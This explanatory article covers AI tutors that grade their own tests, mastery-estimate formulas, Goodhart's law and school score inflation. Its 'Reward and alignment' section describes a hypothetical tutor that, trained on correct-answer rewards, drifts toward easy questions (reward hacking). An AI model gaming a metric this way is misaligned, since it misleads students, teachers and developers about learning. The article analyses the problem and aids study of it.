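# AI tutors that set and grade their own tests

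## What is a tutor that sets and marks its own tests?

A closed-loop tutor is teaching software that gives a lesson, tests the student on it, and uses the result to decide what to teach next and when to stop. The idea is a century old, and recent chatbots have made it easy to apply to almost any subject. The software works to raise the student's test score, which people also use to judge how much the student has learned. Both good teaching and easier questions raise the score, and a score report can look the same in either case.

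Khan Academy, an American non-profit with free online lessons, publishes its rules for rating a learner's skills. Suppose a twelve-year-old is learning to find a percentage of a number. She watches a short lesson and starts an exercise of ten questions, and the program marks each answer immediately. She gets six right, which puts the skill at "Attempted" because her score is below 70%. A summary then shows which skills went up or down and may recommend a lesson, as Khan Academy's *What are Course and Unit Mastery?* explains. She takes the lesson, tries again and gets eight right, which raises the skill to "Familiar". Later, she answers the percentage questions correctly on a unit test that also covers other topics, and the skill moves up to "Proficient". When she does the same on another mixed test, it reaches "Mastered". If she then missed a percentage question, the skill would drop back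 a level.

Those levels are simple thresholds. Many other tutors compute the probability that the student has learned the skill, called a mastery estimate, and update it after every answer.

In both designs the tutor or its maker produces the score, which makes it an in-system measure. An outside measure is a test written, given and marked by people not involved with the tutor. In-system measures can change even when what students know has not. For example, when Khan Academy changed the formula for its "mastery percentage", it warned users that their figure might go up or down.

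### Three ways to close the loop

In the percentages example, the student's marks determined her next exercise. This is the lesson loop, which is what most people mean by adaptive software. i-Ready, Curriculum Associates' reading and mathematics program for American schools, builds each pupil's lesson plan from the pupil's results on its own adaptive test, the Diagnostic, though teachers can change the plan. Tutor AI goes further. *What is Tutor AI and How Can I Use It To Teach?* (Edwards, 2026) describes a program that uses AI to generate a whole course on a topic, including both the lessons and the quizzes. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, now has its own quizzes and a "study mode" that guides students with questions.

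A grade loop forms when the tutor's marks become a grade or certificate that people outside the program rely on. In December 2025, OpenAI launched a course in workplace AI skills inside ChatGPT and described the chatbot as "the tutor, the practice space, and the feedback loop" (OpenAI, 2025). People who finish earn a certificate to show employers. OpenAI brought in outside help with standards from the course platform Coursera, the testing organisation ETS and the credentials company Credly. The course app now runs through Coursera, by invitation only. According to OpenAI's help page, the results of some assessments, such as role-plays, can include a score and a feedback summary written by an AI.

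School systems can end up with a grade loop through ordinary purchasing. Idaho law requires pupils from kindergarten to third grade to take a state reading test twice a year. The Idaho Department of Education's *Idaho Selects Vendor for Required Idaho Reading Indicator Test* (2025) named Amira Learning, which also sells an AI reading tutor, as the test's supplier. The California Department of Education's *Amira Overview* lists the company's screening test at $4.99 per pupil per year, or $20 in a package with the tutor. Amira Learning's *Finally, the Literacy Classroom You’ve Always Envisioned* advertises the combination as "One Learning Loop" and "One source of truth". An Idaho school that also buys the tutor gets its teaching and its official reading scores from the same firm.

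In the maker's loop, which is harder to see from a classroom, the company uses in-system measures to decide how to change the product, to prove that it works, or both. Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, is a well-documented case. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy ran about 20 substantial experiments on it, covering more than 15 million tutoring conversations. In each one, some students got the existing version and others got a changed one. A main measure was "next-item correctness", which is whether a student who has just had help gets the next problem on the same skill right, in the same session and without help. Khan Academy adopts the new version if it has a better than 95% chance of beating the old one and no other tracked measure gets worse. Giving Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers raised next-item correctness by 3.4% and met that standard.

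i-Ready supplies an older example in which the same test did the proving. Curriculum Associates' *Efficacy Research for i-Ready Personalized Instruction* (2020) reported that pupils who used the lessons as intended gained 46% more in reading and 38% more in mathematics than pupils who did not use them. The test that measured the gains was the Diagnostic, which had also chosen the lessons. The company has since widened its evidence, and Curriculum Associates' *Evidence for i‑Ready’s Efficacy* now leans mostly on state examinations.

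OpenAI is building a maker's loop for chatbots in general. Its *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes automatic graders that score students' conversations with ChatGPT for signs of learning, and a mechanism for using the results to improve the models. In Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a self-described cynic objected to a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works. The worry is reasonable but a little hard on OpenAI, since the same system includes third-party tests and can take in exam scores from schools.

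### Goodhart's law, and why the maker's loop matters most

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so every tutor relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Correct answers are a decent proxy as long as nobody relies on them too heavily. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as follows: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure (Thomas, 2026). In *I Don’t Want a Learning Dashboard for My Child*, Thomas, a data scientist, adds that AI often makes the problem worse because it is so effective at optimising metrics.

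A score depends on understanding and on many other things, such as how hard the questions are, how closely they resemble the practice, and how recently the student saw a hint. Anyone who selects whatever raises the score will get gains from all of these, and the gains unrelated to understanding are often the easiest to get.

The harm from a faulty test depends on how its results are used. If the tutor uses them to plan lessons, one student moves on from percentages too early, and a teacher or the next exam will probably catch the mistake. If the results support a certificate, it misleads whoever trusts it. If the company uses them to develop the product, the fault changes every student's lessons, and does so again with each round of development. If the company also relies on the same measure to show that the tutor works, the evidence can look better as the teaching gets worse.

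This could easily start with next-item correctness, which Khan Academy calls a direct measure of "independent learning transfer". Transfer usually means using what one has learned on problems unlike those one practised, but the next item is a very similar problem on the same skill, minutes later. A student could get it right by copying the steps of the last one. Khan Academy also tracks how often Khanmigo gives answers away, how often it makes mathematical errors, and whether students are reasoning or just receiving information. These checks should stop the crudest shortcuts, but they are in-system measures too.

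### From Pressey's machine to chatbots

In 1924 Sidney Pressey, a psychologist at Ohio State University, showed colleagues a testing machine the size of a portable typewriter. Hack Education's *The Automatic Teacher* (2015) reproduces much of his 1926 article about it. A question with four possible answers appeared in a small window, the student pressed one of four keys, the next question rolled up, and a counter at the back kept the score. Raising a lever switched the machine from testing to teaching. Each question then stayed in the window until the student pressed the right key, and the counter recorded every try. Ohio State University's *Sidney L Pressey, Psychology* calls this change his great innovation because it gave students feedback.

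Pressey suggested that a student could run the same sheet through again to measure "progress in mastery". The same questions would then both teach and test, so a student who only remembered that the answer to question five was key four would score as well on the second run as one who knew why.

The machine failed for commercial reasons. It went on sale in 1930 at $15, more than half the cost of a year's schooling per pupil, and the manufacturer stopped production with 69 of the first 250 unsold. The psychologist B. F. Skinner revived the idea in the 1950s with machines of his own.

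Mastery learning, which the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom championed from the 1960s, gave the loop a rule for when to stop. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) defines mastery learning as a method in which students must show a set level of proficiency on earlier material, through checks and targeted corrections, before they advance. Software made the rule practical for whole classes. At Carnegie Mellon University, John Anderson and colleagues built the Cognitive Tutor, which followed students through each step of an algebra problem and kept updating its estimate of how well they had mastered each skill involved. Knowledge tracing, the family of statistical methods behind these estimates, is still widely used.

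In all these systems, people wrote the questions in advance. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can explain a topic, make up a question about it and judge a free-form answer, all in one conversation. A closed-loop tutor therefore no longer needs an item bank, a store of questions that someone could inspect beforehand. Tutors built on these models include Khanmigo, which arrived in March 2023, and study mode, which followed in 2025.

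### How to read a claim that a tutor works

The 2020 i-Ready comparison had a weakness besides its choice of test. Its users had averaged at least 30 minutes a week on the program for at least 18 weeks, and classrooms that manage this may be better run in other ways. Adjusting for earlier scores, as the company did, helps but can't account for every difference between self-selected groups. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the tutor at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start.

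Trials usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. On a bell-shaped distribution, a gain of 1 SD would take a student from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Real effects are much smaller. In *One Click Away* (2026), a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, students assigned to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in remedial mathematics sessions gained 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, or about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. That moves a student from the 50th percentile to roughly the 53rd. On the scale that Curriculum Associates cites, an effect of 0.05 to 0.2 SD is medium for education.

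i-Ready users gained 46% more in reading than the comparison group. That percentage is not an effect size, and converting it to one would require the spread of scores. Its importance also depends on how much the comparison group gained, since a 46% larger gain is trivial if that group barely improved.

### Reward and alignment

Developers need a number that shows whether a change has improved their product. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, who built a tutor at Google, write in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) that optimising a tutor requires measures of teaching success for "hill-climbing". In hill-climbing, developers make a change, keep it if the number rises, and repeat. Khan Academy does this through experiments in which people choose each change.

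In reinforcement learning, a program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. It may repeat this millions of times. For a tutor, the action might be the next exercise or the next sentence of an explanation, and the reward might be one point whenever the student answers the next question correctly. This procedure doesn't check whether the student understands the material, so if easy questions bring in more points than hard ones, training pushes the tutor towards easy questions. Researchers call it reward hacking when a program earns a high reward through behaviour that misses the reward's purpose.

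A tutor is aligned if it pursues what learners and teachers want. A general-purpose chatbot can be misaligned even when no faulty test is involved. Jurenka and colleagues point out that companies train chatbots to be "helpful", so a student who asks for the answer to a homework problem gets it and misses the practice. The student may also wrongly believe they have mastered the material.

This would be easier to fix if people agreed on what a good tutor does. *LearnLM* (2024), a later paper from Google's project, calls ideal tutoring behaviour "prohibitively difficult to define" across so many ages, subjects and cultures. Learners and teachers can also want different things. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* cites a classroom assistant that never showed students finished code. Its users consistently wanted more directness than was good for them, so a tutor that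 maximised their satisfaction would have served them badly.

### The case for closing the loop

The lesson loop can still be a good idea, and its oldest justification is speed. Skinner (1958), in *Teaching Machines*, observed that a corrected exam returned hours or days later hardly changes what the student does, whereas an immediate result can teach. According to *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, later field trials suggest that quick feedback helps the weakest students most.

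How a tutor responds to an error seems to matter more than how well it explains the error. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), explanations from a language model did not reliably work better than showing the correct answer. But when a chatbot stepped in after each mistake and used questions to guide students to the right answer, they learned more of the skills they practised. They also reported more interest and less frustration, although they spent nearly twice as long practising. A tutor can step in like this only if it marks the work itself, immediately.

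Frequent testing itself helps students learn. Psychologists have repeatedly found that recalling an answer helps people remember it better than rereading it does. Students also have less reason to cheat or panic when the result of a test matters little.

Software can also give each student individual attention. Skinner noted that even in a small class the teacher goes too fast for some students and too slowly for others, and with thirty pupils no teacher can keep track of who hesitated over which fraction, but software can. Alpha School is an American chain of private schools that teaches core subjects with AI in two hours a day. Its chief learning scientist, Carl Hendrick, told Krudy and Miller, in *Can AI Teach a Day’s Lessons in Two Hours?*, that its system collects hundreds of data points, including pauses and guesses, and combines them over months. Alpha's results are impressive, but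 they are self-reported and its fees run as high as $75,000, so they are weak evidence of what the software would do elsewhere. There is better evidence for individual attention from people. SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* puts the gains from intensive tutoring at three to more than 15 months of learning. It also notes that many practitioners credit the relationship between tutor and student, which software may not reproduce.

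A state examination comes once a year, too late to choose Tuesday's exercise, so a tutor that adapts has to rely on its own marks for that. Even at Khan Academy, though, those marks are not supposed to settle whether the product works. In Khan Academy's *Built in the Open*, its founder, Sal Khan, names results on interim and end-of-year tests as the main goal. Its chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, told Weiss (2026), in *Kristen’s Corner Winter 2026*, that the organisation is always trying to increase the share of students who bring two skills a week to "Proficient". She also advised schools to ask any provider for evidence that learning on its platform carries over to other assessments.

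## How does the software decide that a student has learned something?

A tutor needs a rule for when to stop asking about percentages and move on. The simplest is a streak rule, under which the student practises until she gets a fixed number of questions right in a row. ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, has used a streak of three. Khan Academy tried ten and found that even this let some students move on too early. *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019) reports that students who had needed many problems to get ten in a row were more likely to miss the next question than those who got ten straight away. A streak rule doesn't account for the student's answers before the streak or for how easy the questions are to guess.

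Bayesian knowledge tracing uses the student's whole record and allows for luck. Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed it for a program that taught students to write code, mostly in Lisp. The program kept a separate estimate of the student's mastery of each of several hundred small coding rules (Corbett and Anderson, 1992, *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*).

### Four numbers and an update

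The method treats a skill as something a student either has or lacks, with nothing in between. It needs four probabilities for each skill:

- the prior, the chance that the student already knows the skill before the first question
- the learning rate *T*, the chance that a student who lacks the skill picks it up at any one practice step
- the slip rate *S*, the chance that a student who knows the skill still answers wrongly
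- the guess rate *G*, the chance that a student who lacks the skill still answers correctly

Developers usually get these numbers by fitting the model to the answers of earlier students, and then use the same four for everyone.

Call the current mastery estimate *p*. After a right answer, the tutor applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

$$p' = \frac{p(1-S)}{p(1-S) + (1-p)G}$$

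The top line is the chance that the student knows the skill and answers correctly. The bottom line is the chance of a correct answer from any cause, including a lucky guess. After a wrong answer the formula becomes:

$$p' = \frac{pS}{pS + (1-p)(1-G)}$$

Either way, the tutor then adds something for the practice itself:

$$p_{\text{next}} = p' + (1-p')T$$

This last step raises the estimate whether or not the student learned anything from the question. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate can never fall below 0.1, even for a student who gets every question wrong.

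Corbett and Anderson's tutor kept setting exercises until the estimate for every rule in the section reached 0.95, which is still the usual threshold. With a higher threshold, fewer students move on too early, but more do practice they don't need.

### Three right answers

Suppose that for the twelve-year-old learning percentages, the prior is 0.3, the learning rate 0.1, the slip rate 0.1 and the guess rate 0.2. She gets the first question right. The top line of the formula is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the bottom line adds 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the chance of a lucky guess, so the estimate rises to 0.27 / 0.41, or 0.66. The practice credit brings it to 0.69. (A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.15.) Two more right answers take her past the threshold, and the tutor marks the skill as mastered.

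Now suppose that the true guess rate is 0.5. The questions might offer only two plausible options, or a hint on the previous problem might have shown her steps that she can copy. Her answers are the same, but they are weaker evidence:

| Right answers in a row | Estimate if the guess rate is 0.2 | Estimate if the guess rate is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
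| 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

At a guess rate of 0.5, the student would need six right answers in a row to pass the 0.95 threshold, but a tutor that still assumes a rate of 0.2 will stop after three. The difference matters most for a student who knows nothing and learns nothing. Such a student gets three right in a row one time in 125 at a guess rate of 0.2, and one time in eight at 0.5. The formula is correct at both rates, but the tutor is using the wrong one, and three right answers don't reveal the error.

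### What 0.98 predicts

In this model, a student who "knows" a skill answers this kind of question correctly 90% of the time, so the software can convert its estimate of whether the student knows the skill into a forecast. At an estimate of 0.98, the student has an 89% chance of getting the next percentage question right. Anyone with the tutor's records can check these forecasts, and the method does fairly well. Corbett and Anderson followed 25 students through 40 required exercises and an average of 23 extra ones that the tutor assigned. Across 203 steps in the required exercises, predicted and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match.

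The model was less accurate at predicting scores on the final quiz. Every student had reached an estimate of at least 0.95 on every rule by then, but those who had needed more exercises to get there did worse on the quiz (a correlation of −0.44). If the estimates had been right, the number of exercises shouldn't have mattered. The final estimates didn't reliably correlate with quiz scores, but estimates computed from the required exercises alone, before the extra practice, did (0.43).

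The correlation is weak partly because the estimates all fell between 0.95 and 1, which left little room for them to correlate with anything. Still, the students' quiz scores differed, and the estimates no longer reflected those differences once the tutor had brought everyone past the mastery threshold. That looks a lot like Goodhart's law. A sample of only 25 students is too small to be sure, and Corbett and Anderson suggested other possible explanations: the quiz used a different coding environment, and some students may have studied harder for it.

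They also suspected that some students had learned rules that worked in the exercises but weren't the intended ones. Lisp programs are built from lists, which can contain other lists. The early exercises used only lists with no other lists inside them, so a student could solve them with an everyday idea of a list and then struggle with nested lists later. The tutor could follow how students manipulated symbols but, they wrote, could not "directly track the student's understanding". Still, in an earlier experiment, quiz scores were higher when the tutor gave the extra practice, so the estimate was useful for assigning work even where it was poor evidence that a student had learned the material.

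The other limits follow from what goes into the formula. The original model has no forgetting, so a student who reaches 0.98 in June still has 0.98 in September. It uses only right and wrong answers, so a student's ability to explain percentages doesn't affect the estimate. The model also covers only the questions labelled as belonging to the skill. If every question under "percentages" asks for a percentage of a round number, the estimate covers only percentages of round numbers. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* lists the need for experts to label questions among the method's weaknesses.

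Practice can also improve a student's immediate performance without improving long-term learning. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 study of arithmetic practice that varied visual cues such as colour and spacing. Some versions improved immediate performance, and different ones improved long-term learning.

### Where the four numbers come from

Nobody can look up a skill's true guess rate. Software searches for the values that best fit past answers, and Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, argued that this search has no single right result. They gave three sets of values with the same learning and slip rates:

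| | Prior | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Set B | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Set C | 0.01 | 0.53 |

All three sets predict that about 53% of students will get the first question right, and their predictions also match each other on every later question. But under set A more than half the class already knew the skill at the start, while under set C almost nobody did. Beck and Chang calculate that the average student needs 24 practice questions to reach mastery under set A and 32 under set C.

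Ten years later, *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) showed that this diagnosis was wrong. Under mild conditions, the data determine the four values. The three sets produce the same average curve but different patterns in individual students' sequences of answers, which a tutor also has. Under set A nobody guesses correctly, so a student who gets the first question right must know the skill and has a 95% chance of getting the second one right. Under set C the first right answer was almost certainly luck, and the chance of a second is 58%. Enough pairs of answers will distinguish the two sets.

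The correction is sound, but it doesn't fix the estimates that tutors actually use. Doroudi and Brunskill identified a separate problem in which the best-fitting values can contradict their intended meaning. Beck and Chang's own data contain extreme examples. They fitted the model to data from 360 children reading aloud to a program that used speech recognition, and treated each word as a skill. With an ordinary fit, the average child would need 302 encounters to master "bought", 5,306 for "Rome" and 22,313 for "twist". When the researchers steered the search towards plausible values, the figures became 24, 16 and 15. Predictive accuracy barely changed (0.614 against 0.620, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so a developer who checks only how well the model predicts answers could release either version. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro (2024), in *Parametric Constraints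 for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, still list multiple workable sets of values among the problems with the standard fitting procedure.

Even sensible values cause problems when one set is used for a whole class. Corbett and Anderson noticed in their later work that the model overestimated weaker students, who then got less practice than they needed. To see how large the effect could be, Doroudi and Brunskill simulated slow and fast learners and fitted one model to the mixture. The tutor passed 5.5% of the slow learners before they had learned the skill, compared with 0.3% of the fast ones. Passing students after three correct answers in a row did worse, at 10.3% of slow learners and 0.9% of fast ones. Giving everybody the same amount of practice would have taken around 46 unnecessary questions per student to match knowledge tracing's gap between slow and fast learners.

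Their second simulation is more worrying. The students learned gradually, getting a little more reliable with each question, while the model still assumed that people either know a skill or don't. The best fit gave a slip rate of about 0.41, meaning that a student who "knows the skill" would get it right only about 59% of the time. The tutor declared mastery when slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly and fast learners 60%. Fitting separate models to the two groups didn't close the gap. These are simulations, and real students presumably fall somewhere between the two kinds. But it is reasonable to assume that students improve gradually, and when they do, "95% sure of mastery" can mean very little.

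### Students who play the tutor

Research by Baker and colleagues in 2004 and 2008 showed that some students exploit the tutor's feedback to get through the exercises without doing the thinking, as Olukola and Rahimi (2026) recount in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers call this gaming the system. These students typically guess rapidly or click through the hints until the last one gives the answer.

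Designers anticipated that some students would click through every hint. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of course notes on the method, only the first attempt at each question counts, and the tutor usually scores a request for help as a wrong answer, so clicking through the hints lowers the tutor's estimate of what the student knows on that question. This scoring doesn't detect a student who then copies the steps on the next question without asking for help. It also penalises students who have a good reason to ask for a hint.

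There is evidence that help can shift the guess rate. Pradhan and colleagues cite a 2008 study of a reading tutor in which help raised the rate of learning but also changed immediate performance by altering how often children guessed correctly. Both effects produce more right answers, so an increase in right answers doesn't necessarily mean that the children learned more.

Gaming also makes the tutor less accurate for students who don't game it. If the fitting data includes both kinds of student, the fitted guess rate will fall between the rates for the two groups. Gamers then pass early because the rate is too low for them, while honest students must do extra work to pass because it is too high for them.

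### Practice that never ends

Other students never reach the threshold. In 2013, Joseph Beck and Yue Gong named this wheel-spinning, after a car stuck in mud. They defined it as failing to master a skill within ten practice opportunities, and counted three right answers in a row as mastery. They found it in about 31% of student–skill pairs in the Cognitive Tutor and 38% in ASSISTments, according to Wan and Beck's *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning*. Students who didn't master a skill quickly tended never to master it.

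Those percentages don't carry over well to other software. In Wan and Beck's data, from a school year of ASSISTments use, the share was about 20%. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Early detection of wheel spinning*, applied the three-in-a-row definition to two algebra sections of MATHia, a successor to the Cognitive Tutor, and to a geometry tutor. They got 6.6%, 0.56% and 10.2%. A second definition, based on whether the model's predictions have levelled off short of mastery, gave 24.2%, 2.17% and 13.2%. Fewer than half of the cases that met either definition met both. Wheel spinning does occur, but its measured frequency depends heavily on the topic and the definition used.

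The mastery estimate is correct in this case, since it stays low for a student who hasn't learned. The problem is that the software responds by assigning more of the same. A student who can't add fractions because she never understood equivalent fractions won't learn how by doing more addition problems. Wan and Beck found that students in the bottom fifth for prerequisite knowledge got stuck 50% of the time, compared with 10% in the top fifth. Missing prerequisites are the obvious explanation but perhaps not the only one, because a student's results on two randomly chosen skills predicted getting stuck about as well as prerequisite knowledge did.

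Wheel-spinning probably contributes to gaming too. *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors* (Rodrigo and Beck, 2014) found that the two went together among students in the Philippines, and its causal analysis suggested that getting stuck leads to gaming. Confusion, but not boredom, seemed to cause the wheel-spinning. The data are observational, so the direction of cause is tentative, but it makes sense. Under a mastery rule, a stuck student can finish the exercise only by raising the software's estimate of what she knows, so if she can't do that by learning, she has a reason to try gaming.

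### Neural networks and language models

Since 2015, researchers have increasingly replaced the four numbers with neural networks. Deep Knowledge Tracing, the first well-known version, uses a student's whole history across all skills to predict the next answer, based on patterns learned from past data. Later versions also learn which earlier answers matter most for the current question. They predict better than the classic model, partly because they can use a student's results on one skill to forecast another. Pradhan and colleagues report that this lead narrows on several datasets when the classic model includes forgetting. However, nobody can read the network's internal state. It contains no guess rate to inspect, so people can't spot an absurd one as they could with the 22,313 encounters with "twist".

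Better prediction doesn't help much with gaming, because the network is still trained to predict the student's next answer inside the tutor. If a student copies steps from the last hint and the trick keeps working, her next answer will be right, and a perfect predictor would forecast that. A developer could give the network data on response times and hint use and have it flag suspicious patterns, but somebody would first have to decide that right answers obtained this way shouldn't count.

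A neural network can at most give an earlier warning of wheel-spinning, and the warning doesn't show what to teach instead. Zhang and colleagues compared several detectors, including two neural networks. A simpler method called a random forest was the most consistent, and a model that used only the percentage of correct answers often did nearly as well. Almost all the detectors performed poorly in the first three steps under the three-in-a-row definition.

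Some recent work keeps the four numbers but tries to estimate them better. In 2025, *Optimizing Bayesian Knowledge Tracing with Neural Network Parameter Generation* used a neural network to produce them. Pradhan and colleagues' software reports a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best guess, which would let a developer see when the data can't support a confident conclusion. Both approaches still assume that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and that assumption caused the problem in the second simulation.

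Many newer models include a rate of forgetting, but researchers typically choose it to improve the fit and seldom test whether the data can reveal its true value, as *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) points out. In that paper's model, a specially designed practice schedule made it possible to recover the rate exactly, but ordinary observational data did not. A tutor that includes a forgetting rate therefore hasn't necessarily measured how fast its students forget.

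Language models can judge learning from more than right and wrong answers. OpenAI's automatic graders, for instance, look for signs of learning in whole conversations. A language model can assess a student's explanation of why 20% of 50 is 10, or detect that she asked for the answer twice before giving it. In principle, this could reveal copying that a record of right and wrong answers would miss. But a student can also repeat the tutor's explanation back to it. A language model's verdict of "mastered" also has no slip or guess rate, so its reliability is unknown until somebody compares such verdicts with what students can do later.

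Some new systems also use the old formulas. *BEAGLE* (2026) describes a simulated student, a language model that plays a learner writing code. An automatic grader marks the code, and knowledge tracing turns the marks into a probability for each skill. The program uses that probability to label the skill unknown, partly known or mastered, and passes the label to the language model. A skill counts as mastered from 0.7 upwards. With the paper's values (a prior of 0.10, a learning rate of 0.25, a slip rate of 0.05 and a guess rate of 0.20), two right answers are enough, raising the estimate to 0.51 and then 0.87.

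Olukola and Rahimi's simulated tutoring environment uses the knowledge-tracing estimate as the student's knowledge, so a tutor that raises the estimate has, by definition, taught the student something. The simulated student can't forget over the summer or learn the wrong rule for lists.

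## What did schools learn about teaching to the test?

Teaching to the test was a problem in schools decades before it was one in tutoring software. In the 1980s and 1990s, American states increasingly rewarded and punished schools, teachers and pupils according to test scores. By 2002, 20 states penalised school staff for poor results and 25 made promotion or graduation depend on a test (Jacob, 2002, *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*). Many of the same schools also gave a second test that affected nobody's job, so researchers could check whether gains on the first test appeared on the second. In the best-known cases, most of the gain did not.

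School accountability and tutoring software also share an origin. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, trace the modern school test partly to the programmed lessons of Skinner's era and the pass marks in Bloom's mastery learning. In the 1970s, states made the pass mark a requirement for high-school graduation, and at least 29 had done so by the end of the decade.

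### One test, two skills

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examined what happens when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. One of its main examples was the ongoing debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing to focus on the basic skills on the exam.

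In the model, a teacher decides how much effort to put into each task. She gets a fixed wage plus a bonus on each measured result, and the arrangement is worth this much to her:

$$\beta + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\mu_i(t) - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,\alpha^{\top}\Sigma\,\alpha$$

β is the fixed wage, α*ᵢ* is the bonus rate on result *i*, and μ*ᵢ*(*t*) is the result she can expect from her efforts *t*. *C*(*t*) is what those efforts cost her. The last term is a deduction for risk. It grows with her dislike of uncertainty (*r*) and the random error in the measurements (Σ).

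Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that *C* depends only on the teacher's total effort, so an hour on one task tires her as much as an hour on any other. She therefore gives each hour to whichever task adds most to her pay. A bonus for exam results may make her work more, but it also leads her to spend less time on tasks that carry no bonus.

The case for rewarding one activity therefore gets weaker as competing activities get harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage, even when a good test exists and teachers would respond strongly to a bonus. A teacher on a flat wage gains nothing by favouring the exam, so she can divide her time as the school asks. This works only if she would make a decent effort without a bonus.

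Suppose a teacher has ten hours to split between skill A, which is on the test, and skill B, which isn't. The amount the class learns of each skill is the square root of the hours spent on it, so early hours teach more than later ones. An even split produces the most total learning, √5 + √5 = 4.47. If she spends all ten hours on A, the total is √10 = 3.16. Total learning falls by 29%, but the test score reflects only the 41% rise in skill A.

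Now suppose the test gives B half the weight of A. A teacher who cares only about the score will move hours around until one more minute on either skill adds the same number of points. That happens when she spends four times as long on A as on B, or eight hours and two. Total learning is then 4.24, or 95% of the maximum. Other weights give these results:

| Weight of B on the test (A = 1) | Hours on A and B | Total learning | Share of the maximum |
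|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 71% |
| 0.25 | 9.4 and 0.6 | 3.83 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 8 and 2 | 4.24 | 95% |
| 1 | 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 100% |

A test can be quite lopsided and still do little harm, as long as it covers everything to some degree. But I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages.

The square root makes the first few minutes on a neglected skill unusually productive, and a skill that takes many hours to show progress would suffer more. The example also fixes the total at ten hours, although a bonus is meant to make people work harder. Still, a teacher who taught only A would need 20 hours to bring total learning back to 4.47.

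### Seven kinds of test preparation

Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher at Harvard and former schoolteacher, has done much to distinguish good test preparation from bad. In *Measuring Up* (2008), he describes an employer who tests applicants' vocabulary with 40 words. Applicants know far more than 40 words, so the test is useful only as a sample. If somebody teaches each applicant those 40 words just before the test, nearly everyone scores well and the employer can no longer tell who has the larger vocabulary, even though nothing was wrong with the words themselves. Koretz calls this score inflation, meaning that scores rise more than the learning they are supposed to measure.

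He distinguishes seven kinds of preparation. Within reason, working more effectively, teaching more and working harder produce real gains that also appear on other tests, while cheating produces none. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her classes answers to the statewide test in 1989 to improve her own rating.

The other three (reallocation, alignment and coaching) can produce real gains, score inflation or both. Reallocation means moving time and effort towards what the test covers. If pupils do badly on simple equations, their teacher should spend more time on equations. Whether the resulting score is misleading depends on what she drops to make room. Alignment means matching lessons and tests to official standards. Many policymakers regard it as a safeguard, but Koretz calls it "just reallocation by another name". By his reasoning, alignment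 is useful when the neglected material doesn't matter much.

Coaching concentrates on small details of the test itself. Koretz's slides, *Learning From Research on Test Based Accountability*, include a commercial guide's advice that pupils memorise two common sets of side lengths for right-angled triangles, 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because examiners keep using them. They also include a review-sheet question about how much each member of a band must raise if the total is $12,000. The exam had the same question, but with cheerleaders and $420.

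Coaching distorts a score more deeply than reallocation does. Applicants who learned the 40 words do know those words, even if the score is a poor measure of the rest of their vocabulary. A pupil who has learned to eliminate wrong options can answer an equation question correctly without being able to solve the equation, so the score overstates the pupil's mastery even of the material on the test.

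### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky designed its state test, KIRIS, when policymakers hoped that a different kind of exam would avoid the problems of teaching to the test. KIRIS was one of several systems that used performance assessments, in which pupils carry out tasks or write out answers. *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (Koretz and Barron, 1999) compared its results with those of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils across the country and has no consequences for their schools. Between 1992 and 1994, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.76 standard deviations on KIRIS but fell by 0.03 on NAEP.

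In Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Kentucky teachers attributed the early gains in scores much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. Teachers also moved maths and science lessons between grades to match the subject tested in each grade.

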